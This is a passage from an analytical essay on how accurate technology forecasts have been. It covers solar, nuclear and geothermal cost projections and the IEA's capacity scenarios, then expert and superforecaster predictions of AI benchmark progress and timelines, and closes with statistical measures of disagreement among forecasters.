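Meng and colleagues think the shared bias probably came from structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy, social pressure and markets. This would explain the models' errors well, because a model that extends past trends can't account for a new wave of subsidies. Experts could have anticipated one, so their errors need a further explanation. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs within ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast.

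An older survey shows that solar specialists were cautious about how far prices would fall. Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008), in *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, asked 18 of them about the future price of solar panels. Their answers implied a high chance that some type of panel would cost $1.20 per watt by 2030, but only seven thought $0.30 was more likely than not. The market price fell below $1.20 by about 2012 and below $0.30 by about 2018. A group that had expected this fall would have given $0.30 much better odds, though the outcome doesn't refute an expert who gave it a 40% chance.

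The way researchers question experts also affects their forecasts. In *The impact of expert selection, elicitation design and R&D assumptions*, Diaz Anadon, Liu and colleagues combined five solar surveys covering 66 experts and found that in-person interviews were associated with lower forecasts of 2030 costs. Some of the experts' apparent pessimism may therefore come from the survey format.

### Solar prices up to 2025

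The bias didn't end in 2019. Lafond and colleagues' method also gives a range for a $100 solar panel ten years ahead. The variance of its log cost is approximately

σ² × (1 + ρ)² / (1 + ρ²) × (τ + τ²/(T − 1)).

For solar, the yearly noise σ is 0.145, the carry-over of shocks ρ is 0.19, the record T is 41 years and the horizon τ is 10 years. These values give a standard deviation of 0.60, a median of $30 and an 80% range from $14 to $64.

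Chinese factory prices for panels fell from roughly 60 cents per watt in 2015 to 10 cents in 2025. After inflation, a panel that cost $100 in 2015 cost about $12 in 2025, just below the bottom of that range. The forecast assumed that cumulative production would grow 24-fold, but world solar capacity grew only a little more than tenfold. Given the actual growth, the experience curve would have predicted a price of about $40, which is further from $12 than the original forecast was.

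However, these are prices, which can fall below costs. By 2024 China had far more panel factories than the market needed, and several of the largest makers were selling at a loss. Buyers in the United States, who faced tariffs, also paid two or three times the Chinese price. The cost of making a panel has therefore probably fallen by less than these prices have, and may be within the forecast range.

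### The agency that kept missing solar

The best-known errors in energy forecasting are underestimates of how much solar capacity the world would build. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. The 2009 edition projected that solar capacity would grow from about 23 GW to 244 GW by 2030, a level the world passed in 2016. The 2010 edition projected 180 GW by 2024, but the world reached that level around the start of 2015 and had about ten times as much by the end of 2024.

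Through most of the 2010s, the IEA's main scenario projected that the world would add about as much solar capacity each year as it had in the latest year on record, sometimes for decades. This applies the no-change rule to annual additions, in an industry whose cumulative output was growing by more than a third a year. Extending that growth from 23 GW in 2009 gives about 210 GW for 2016 and about 2,700 GW for 2024. The actual figures were about 300 GW and roughly 2,000 GW. The growth rate comes partly from years after 2009, which makes the trend rule look more accurate than it should, but the rule would have easily beaten the IEA's scenario even with a much lower rate.

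Greenpeace, a campaign group, came closer than the IEA by projecting 921 GW of solar capacity for 2030, though the world passed that figure in 2022. Its success isn't strong evidence of skill, because a group that is always optimistic about clean energy will look accurate whenever clean energy grows quickly.

More recent editions have been closer but still low. In 2023, the IEA's main scenario projected that the world would add 500 GW of solar in 2030. Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, put the amount added in 2024 at 452 GW. Counts that use the rated output of the panels, rather than of the equipment that connects them to the grid, put it at nearly 600 GW.

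The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its main scenario describes what would happen if governments kept to the policies they had already adopted or announced. That makes it a conditional forecast, and the condition repeatedly failed to hold as China and other countries expanded their support for solar. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* also distinguishes projections that assume particular conditions from those meant to be as realistic as possible, and adds that the second kind is often wrong too.

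The first year or two after each edition offers a test of the reply, because policies had little time to change. Even then, actual additions often exceeded the scenario, which suggests that the model was at fault as well as the assumption of unchanged policies. A second test uses the IEA's separate annual report on renewables, which contains what the agency calls forecasts. In 2022 the agency raised its five-year forecast for new renewable capacity by nearly 30% from the previous year's, its largest upward revision. Much of this increase followed new policies in Europe, the United States and China, which partly supports the reply. But if governments keep adding policies, a scenario that leaves them out will still be too low for planning a power grid.

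The IEA does not always revise its renewable forecasts upward. In 2025 it cut its forecast of renewable growth to 2030 by about 5%, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China. An analyst who routinely raised IEA figures would have got the direction of that revision wrong.

The IEA's record on costs is harder to grade. Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025), in *Clean technology cost projections*, collected its projections from 2000 to 2024 for a dataset drawn from 114 studies. The 2014, 2015 and 2017 editions gave no construction costs for renewables, so the researchers estimated them by dividing projected investment by projected new capacity. For 2018 and 2019, they averaged figures for India, China, the European Union and the United States. An error in a figure derived this way may come from the agency's projections or from the researchers' method. The researchers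 also say that recent studies have found many projections too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

The researchers dropped data points far from the average if no regional or technical difference explained them. This makes sense for choosing typical model inputs, but not for grading forecasts. A 2010 forecast that solar prices would fall by 90% would have been right even though it would have looked like an outlier.

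### When costs go up

Nuclear forecasts have erred in the opposite direction. A review cited by Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Reactors have also become more expensive worldwide as countries built more of them, though Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, cite evidence from South Korea that a country can make reactors cheaper with practice.

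*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) found that cost estimates for large construction projects were too low nine times out of ten. It argues that if the causes were honest mistakes and the difficulty of prediction, the errors would be split more evenly between overestimates and underestimates. Planners can't predict which geological or safety problem a project will have, but they can learn from past projects that it will probably have one, and budget for it.

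Lopsided errors don't by themselves show that forecasters were dishonest. If one change in policy or industry affects every project, honest forecasters can all miss in the same direction. Solar cost forecasts were mostly too high, and it's hard to see what most of those forecasters gained by making panels look expensive. Dishonesty is a more plausible explanation for nuclear power and public works, because the people who make the estimates often want approval to build, and a low estimate helps them get it.

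Geothermal power, which uses heat from underground, is a newer case. Mueller and colleagues compiled data on all 514 plants built over seventy years, 206 of them with known costs. They estimate that each doubling of capacity raised costs by about 20%, with a 90% confidence interval from 3% to 41%. Yet in a 2024 report that used expert elicitation, the IEA projected that geothermal costs could fall by as much as 80% by 2035. This projection may be too optimistic, unlike the IEA's solar forecasts, which were too cautious.

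Even if geothermal costs fell as quickly as solar's, by 23% per doubling of capacity, an 80% fall would take about six doublings, to roughly 70 times today's capacity. The world added 0.2 GW of geothermal capacity in 2024. The best counterargument is that hopes for cheaper geothermal rest partly on new designs, such as using fracking to open up hot rock that holds little water. These designs have almost no installed capacity, so six doublings might not take long. Mueller and colleagues still think their costs are unlikely to fall rapidly worldwide.

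The study also draws on 51 interviews with specialists to explain why experience hasn't made geothermal cheaper. Developers used the hottest and most accessible sites first, so later plants had to drill deeper or settle for cooler rock. Each site has its own geology and local rules, and much of the skill belongs to drilling crews who can't easily pass it on. A solar factory, by contrast, makes the same panel millions of times. Geothermal costs did fall by 18% per doubling in the United States, but they rose by 53% in New Zealand.

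Lafond and colleagues' hindcasts don't test how well the experience curve predicts technologies that didn't improve, because Farmer and Lafond had already dropped them. The most important judgement is whether a technology's costs will fall, and a forecaster who assumes they will has already made it.

Even for products that do get cheaper, the forecast depends on what counts as experience. Atouife and Jenkins report about 24 GW of existing electrolyser capacity, almost all of it alkaline machines in the chlorine industry. Suppose that firms install another 24 GW of proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers and that each doubling of total capacity cuts costs by 20%. If both types share one experience curve, capacity doubles once and PEM costs fall by 20%. If PEM has its own curve and starts from 1 GW (an invented figure), its capacity doubles about 4.6 times and costs fall by about 65%.

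The researchers' own projections differ just as sharply depending on whether PEM and Western alkaline equipment are assumed to share a learning curve. PEM equipment stays more expensive throughout if they do, but eventually becomes cheaper if each type has its own curve. Both assumptions are defensible, because the two types use different materials and factories but may share some suppliers and know-how. A published range that allows for uncertainty about the learning rate but not about this choice will be too narrow, the same fault that Meng and colleagues found in the experts' forecasts.

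### Getting better ranges from experts

When a technology has no cost history, experts may be the only source to consult, so it's worth trying to improve their answers. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) proposes combining, over several rounds, the judgements of technical specialists with those of people who study policy and how technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on the political, economic and social factors that could affect a technology gave wider ranges than people who had no help.

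Widening a forecast range improves its quantile score only if outcomes fall outside the original range often enough. Suppose an expert gives $40 and $60 as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a future cost. Stretching the range to $30–$70 adds $2 to her penalty when the cost lands between $40 and $60, but reduces it by $8 when the cost lands $10 or more outside the original range. If we ignore smaller misses, the wider range lowers her average penalty when these large misses happen more than about one time in five. Energy experts seem to have missed often enough for wider ranges to improve their scores, but the pilot measured the width of the ranges, not whether they contained the outcome.

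Another remedy is to show experts how far earlier forecasts missed before they make new ones. Feedback has improved weather forecasts, but weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, while an energy expert may wait ten years. Past surveys could provide feedback sooner. Before giving a range for 2035, a solar expert could see how many specialists in 2008 had doubted that panels would ever get as cheap as they were ten years later. But experts could overcorrect. Someone who went by solar's record would lower every cost forecast, which would have made the nuclear ones even worse. It is safer to use past errors to set the width of a range than to shift its centre.

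Experts learn from cost data without special training. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, a repeat survey, wind specialists expected costs to fall by 37% to 49% by 2050. The paper attributes the lower costs to reductions over the previous five years and to the progress experts still expected. But revising a forecast after prices have fallen is different from predicting the fall, and a random walk forecast makes the same revision automatically.

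Sievert and colleagues (2024) ask experts to rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising, instead of asking them to forecast its cost. They then look up how quickly costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings and apply those rates to the new one. These questions suit engineers much better, because someone who builds geothermal wells knows how much they differ from site to site but may have no special insight into their price in 2035. The method also gives solar panels and nuclear reactors different forecasts based on these ratings, whereas a general correction for pessimism would adjust both in the same way.

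Mueller and colleagues used expert ratings of technology characteristics to judge the new geothermal designs. They concluded that in suitable countries costs may fall faster with experience than they have for existing plants, though worldwide costs are unlikely to fall as they did for other renewables. Hindsight could distort such ratings, since an expert may call solar panels simple partly because they became cheap. To test the method, researchers could collect ratings now for technologies such as electrolysers, publish the cost ranges they imply, and in ten years compare the accuracy of those ranges with that of a direct expert forecast and a simple time trend.

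## Checking recent forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasters often find out within three years whether they were right, much sooner than energy experts do, because companies regularly publish their new models' scores on standard tests called benchmarks. Several large sets of AI forecasts have already resolved, and in most of them people gave probabilities or numbers that can be scored.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

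*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 to collect forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

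By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of these concerned AI performance on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for school students). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

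| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, the figures are presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached. Both groups expected too little progress, but the superforecasters did worse, because the experts gave each outcome two to four times as high a probability. Language models improved at many things at once, so the four outcomes are not independent and together provide little more evidence than one would. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios and conclude that the results were about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

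The forecasters also expected companies to increase their spending on AI slowly, which probably explains part of the error. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with the assumptions of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts by 6% to 20%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. The superforecasters estimated that the largest training runs at the time cost $35 million. At 11% growth a year, that cost would take ten years to reach $100 million. OpenAI released GPT-4 five months after the tournament, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model had cost more than $100 million.

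Forecasters had underestimated progress on MATH before. In an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and superforecasters both gave very low probabilities to the scores that models later reached, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

The tournament's forecasters made the opposite error about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year, and the experts' was 0.60 million. These forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount, 0.01 million tonnes.

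The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in all six cases. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, so their better AI forecasts may reflect a general optimism about technology rather than knowledge of AI. As with solar and nuclear costs, no single correction would have fixed both errors.

### What the tournament found about accuracy

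Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The experts and superforecasters differed a good deal in their AI forecasts, but those questions were a small part of the total, so their similar overall accuracy doesn't mean the two groups are interchangeable on AI.

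Individual forecasters did not beat either the no-change rule or the trend rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. On the MATH benchmark, however, the no-change rule would have predicted the 2022 score and missed all the improvement since. The result therefore supports starting from a simple rule, but not trusting the no-change rule in a field that is moving quickly.

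The correlations between participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently think the risks higher or lower than the least accurate quarter did. The organisers had hoped to learn from short-run accuracy whose views on long-run risk to believe, but neither the people most worried about AI nor those least worried can cite the tournament as proof of better judgement.

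Luck may have hidden a modest relationship between skill and beliefs about risk, because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. If skill explained a quarter of the variation in people's scores and luck explained the rest, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as only 0.2. The questions covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and someone can be good at forecasting hydrogen prices without special insight into AI risk.

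### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in the summer of 2025. Each month it collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and compares them with those of the general public. Because panel members answer repeatedly, the institute can tell whether individuals have changed their minds. If a survey used new respondents each time, its results could shift just because different people answered.

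In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the best score that AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast almost five years early. Forecasts also varied widely around the median, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting a score of at least 60% by 2030.

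The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores may be lower, but the institute will resolve the question at 33% or higher regardless. A reader of the institute's post added that the set had only 15 problems. When the institute asked the question, the best models had each solved one of them, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The question also counts the best score by any model, which makes a high score by luck more likely. The experts probably did expect too little progress, but the difference between 14% and 33% is weaker evidence of this than it appears.

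In spring 2026 the institute asked about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long those tasks take a person. METR times skilled people on software tasks ranging from seconds to many hours, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% or 80%. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours should complete about 80% of tasks that take a person three hours, though the model may need only minutes.

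The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's forecast with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' median will prove too low if the record rises by more than another 10% before the year ends.

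The experts' forecast was close to an extrapolation of the long-run trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months, which was the long-run rate METR had reported in 2025 for its 50% horizon. But METR had also noted that recent models were improving faster, with a doubling time of about four months, and that rate would have given more than six hours. A forecast based on the trend therefore depended on which rate the forecaster chose.

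The panel's longer forecasts fit poorly with its forecasts for 2026. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Starting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, the horizon would have to double only about every two and a half to three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown. A shortage of money or computing power, for example, could be a good reason to expect such a sharp slowdown, and some panellists may have allowed for the chance that METR stops publishing the measure. Still, anyone using the 2030 forecast should ask the experts why they expected progress to slow so suddenly.

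### Forecasters who expected fast progress

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey about 2025 whose respondents expected much faster AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of the 421 participants expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Most participants with AI experience had five years or less. In the table, figures in brackets include o3, a model that OpenAI announced around the time of the survey.

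| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
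| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

These forecasts were much better than those in the 2022 tournament, but the comparison isn't fair because the horizon was one year instead of up to three, and the survey's respondents had seen two more years of rapid improvement. The survey also attracted people who already thought AI was advancing quickly, so their accuracy in a fast year doesn't show that they would have predicted a slow one.

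The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with several colleagues in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of the year. The same group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated how fast each quantity it had forecast for 2025 actually moved. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

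That figure depends on the averaging method. The mean of the 15 predictions was 0.75 and the median was 0.84, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. The authors averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating, a sensible choice that, to their credit, made their own forecast look worse.

The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, while its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI also seemed to be speeding up software research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much it was already helping when they wrote the scenario.

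METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory on the graph they published, which contained an error. The 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast, because readers could use only what they were shown. The 1.04 is more useful for judging the underlying model. The authors also judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace, though they admit that at least one was easy.

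At 65% of the scenario's speed, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, had already put full automation of coding three to five years later than the authors' earlier model did.

In November 2026 they changed direction, mainly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. METR had also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. That miss is nearly as bad as the superforecasters'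 2.3% for the Olympiad, even though these forecasters are known for expecting too much. All of them now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's overall speed-up, so the new forecast rests on an uncertain number from one company. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50%. He also argues that the forecasters should have updated months earlier, based on what the companies were already reporting.

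Other bold forecasts were more clearly wrong. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. For the same year, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics. None did, and his forecast is easier to score than Musk's.

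*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight major predictions as on track and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are open or too early to grade. The essay's success rate is three in four only if those four are excluded and "on track" counts as correct. Predictions that are on track could still fail, and human-level AI, the prediction that made the essay famous, might not arrive by 2027.

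Some people who had thought very fast progress plausible revised their views during 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the chance of full automation of AI research before 2028 because progress that year had not been unusually fast. This was a reasonable response to the evidence, but if the *AI 2027* team's latest estimate is right, it moved the forecast in the wrong direction. That can happen to careful forecasters whenever the evidence is noisy.

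### How the AI Impacts dates moved

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks most respondents about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the rest about machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two questions describe nearly the same event. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each outcome. The first three rows come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the 2024 figures come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

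| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for tasks barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. None of these forecasts has resolved, so we can't yet tell which survey was right. But the change shows that researchers in 2022 did not expect the following year's progress, or they would have already given earlier dates. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change.

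The answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2023 the forecast dates for machines doing every task and every job were 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They also asked about timing in two ways. Some respondents named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The 50% point for tasks was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second, a larger difference than the 13-year shift between surveys. The shift is still real, because both surveys combined the two wordings and even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined 2022 date.

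Forecasts for particular tasks moved less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average date came forward by one year. Compared with 2016, forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Some of that delay may be an artefact, because the researchers kept tasks in the survey even if AI could arguably already do them, such as writing a good high-school history essay. A respondent in 2023 who thinks AI can already do a task can't name a year before 2023, even if the 2016 forecast was 2021.

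AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. About 10% of the people it invited responded, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed those invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the survey draws on. These researchers have seen the newest systems, but they also have financial and professional reasons to believe in them.

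### What a benchmark forecast tests

Benchmark scores are easy to check, but people disagree mostly about how AI might affect research and the economy. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench, which METR designed to measure automation of AI research, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. Companies also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so a forecaster who knows what companies are aiming for can predict a score correctly without knowing how useful the model will be.

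A more basic problem is that the two sides may predict the same scores. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that transformative AI is decades away. His disagreement with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, is largely about how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. If both correctly predict a score of 80%, the result can't favour either. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did predict higher scores on average, but they were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

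Economic outcomes were harder to forecast. Respondents to that survey forecast AI companies' revenue at about half its actual level. Part of the error came from the organisers' starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But even if the correct figure of about $6.4 billion had tripled, as the more optimistic respondents described, revenue would have reached only $19.2 billion. The same respondents overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Forecasters can therefore be right about what AI can do but overestimate or underestimate how the world responds.

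The time horizon is closer to real work than most benchmarks, but it is hard to translate into research speed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used it to predict when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they call this method seriously flawed, because nobody knows what time horizon such tools would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, by estimating how long the gain in speed takes to double. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and the next two doublings would make them 2 and then 3 times as fast.

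How much AI speeds up work is closer to what people disagree about than a test score is, but it is much harder to measure. METR's randomised trial with early-2025 tools found that experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use AI. Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. These results could both be right, because the tools and settings differed, but the second relies on people's own impressions. Faster coding also speeds up research by less than it speeds up coding, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

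Even so, beliefs about capabilities seem to affect what people expect from the economy. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, where the research took place. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. People who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. This suggests the groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs. But the link is between two forecasts, and both groups could be wrong about how AI capabilities would affect unemployment.

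## Measuring how far forecasters disagree

Surveys of forecasters often report disagreement as the gap between two groups' medians. In METR's 2025 pilot, for example, the experts gave a median chance of 20% that AI progress would speed up sharply, and the superforecasters gave 8%. Whether 12 points is a large gap depends on how it is measured and on how much the members of each group differ among themselves. A good measure also has to separate disagreement between people from each person's own uncertainty.

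### Four simple measures

Suppose five people give an event chances of 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 65%. Four of them nearly agree and one dissents, but neither the standard deviation nor the interquartile range shows this. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is 23 percentage points, which suggests a badly split panel. Without the dissenter, it would be below three points. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, runs from 8% to 12%, a width of only four points, which suggests near agreement. It would be the same if the dissenter had said 13% instead of 65%.

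The gap between group medians does not show how much the groups overlap. Two groups with medians of 20% and 8% might have no answers in common, or their answers might cover almost the same range.

The gap in log-odds suits small probabilities better. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Going from 8% to 20% raises the log-odds by 1.06, because the odds become 2.9 times as high. On this scale, 0.1% and 1% are about as far apart as 50% and 91%. That hides a large practical difference, because forecasters who say 0.1% and 1% agree that the event almost certainly won't happen. The gap is also infinite if one person says 0% and another doesn't.

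All four measures compare a single number per person. Two people whose median date for a new technology is 2040 have a gap of zero, even if one is nearly certain it will arrive between 2038 and 2042 and the other thinks 2028 and 2080 are both quite possible.

### Two panels with the same forecast

Two hypothetical panels of ten people each forecast the same event. On the united panel, everyone gives it a 30% chance. On the divided panel, five people say 10% and five say 50%. The most common way to combine such answers is the linear pool, a weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, points out that if all members give the same probability, the pooled forecast equals it. With equal weights, both panels have a pooled forecast of 30%.

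Both panels would get the same number in a headline, but they call for different responses. The two camps on the divided panel must have different information or interpret it differently, so getting them to talk could improve the forecast. Members of the united panel may have nothing more to learn from each other and have to wait for new evidence.

Economists who study surveys make the same distinction. *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, by Binder, McElroy and Sheng, measures uncertainty by the spread of one person's distribution and disagreement by the spread of expectations across people. A panel can have a lot of either one without the other. If three people out of ten are certain that an event will happen and seven are certain that it won't, the pooled forecast is again 30%, but nobody on the panel is uncertain.

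### Splitting the pool's uncertainty

A simple identity puts uncertainty and disagreement on the same scale. Let pᵢ be each forecaster's probability, wᵢ her weight (the weights add up to 1) and P the pool. A forecaster who believes p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) if she states it. This is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%, so it measures her uncertainty. Disagreement, D, is the weighted average of (pᵢ − P)², the squared distance from the pool. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus this spread, so

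Σ wᵢpᵢ² = P² + D.

Subtracting both sides from P, which equals Σ wᵢpᵢ, and rearranging gives

P(1 − P) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + D.

The pool's uncertainty is therefore the forecasters' average uncertainty plus their disagreement. Similar algebra works once the outcome y is known (1 if the event happened, 0 if not):

Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − y)² = (P − y)² + D.

The pool's Brier score is therefore always better than its members' average score by exactly D. The table shows that both results hold for two forecasters who say 10% and 50%.

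| | Says 10% | Says 50% | Average of the two | Pool (30%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Brier score if it happens | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that both results hold for all kernel scores, a family that includes the Brier score and the CRPS. The version for point forecasts and squared error dates back at least to 1983. A kernel score starts from a distance L between two outcomes. For the CRPS, L is the number of years or dollars between them. For the Brier score, it is 1 if the outcomes differ and 0 if they are the same. If X and X′ are two independent draws from a forecast F, and E means the average over such draws, the penalty is

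S(F, y) = E L(X, y) − ½ E L(X, X′).

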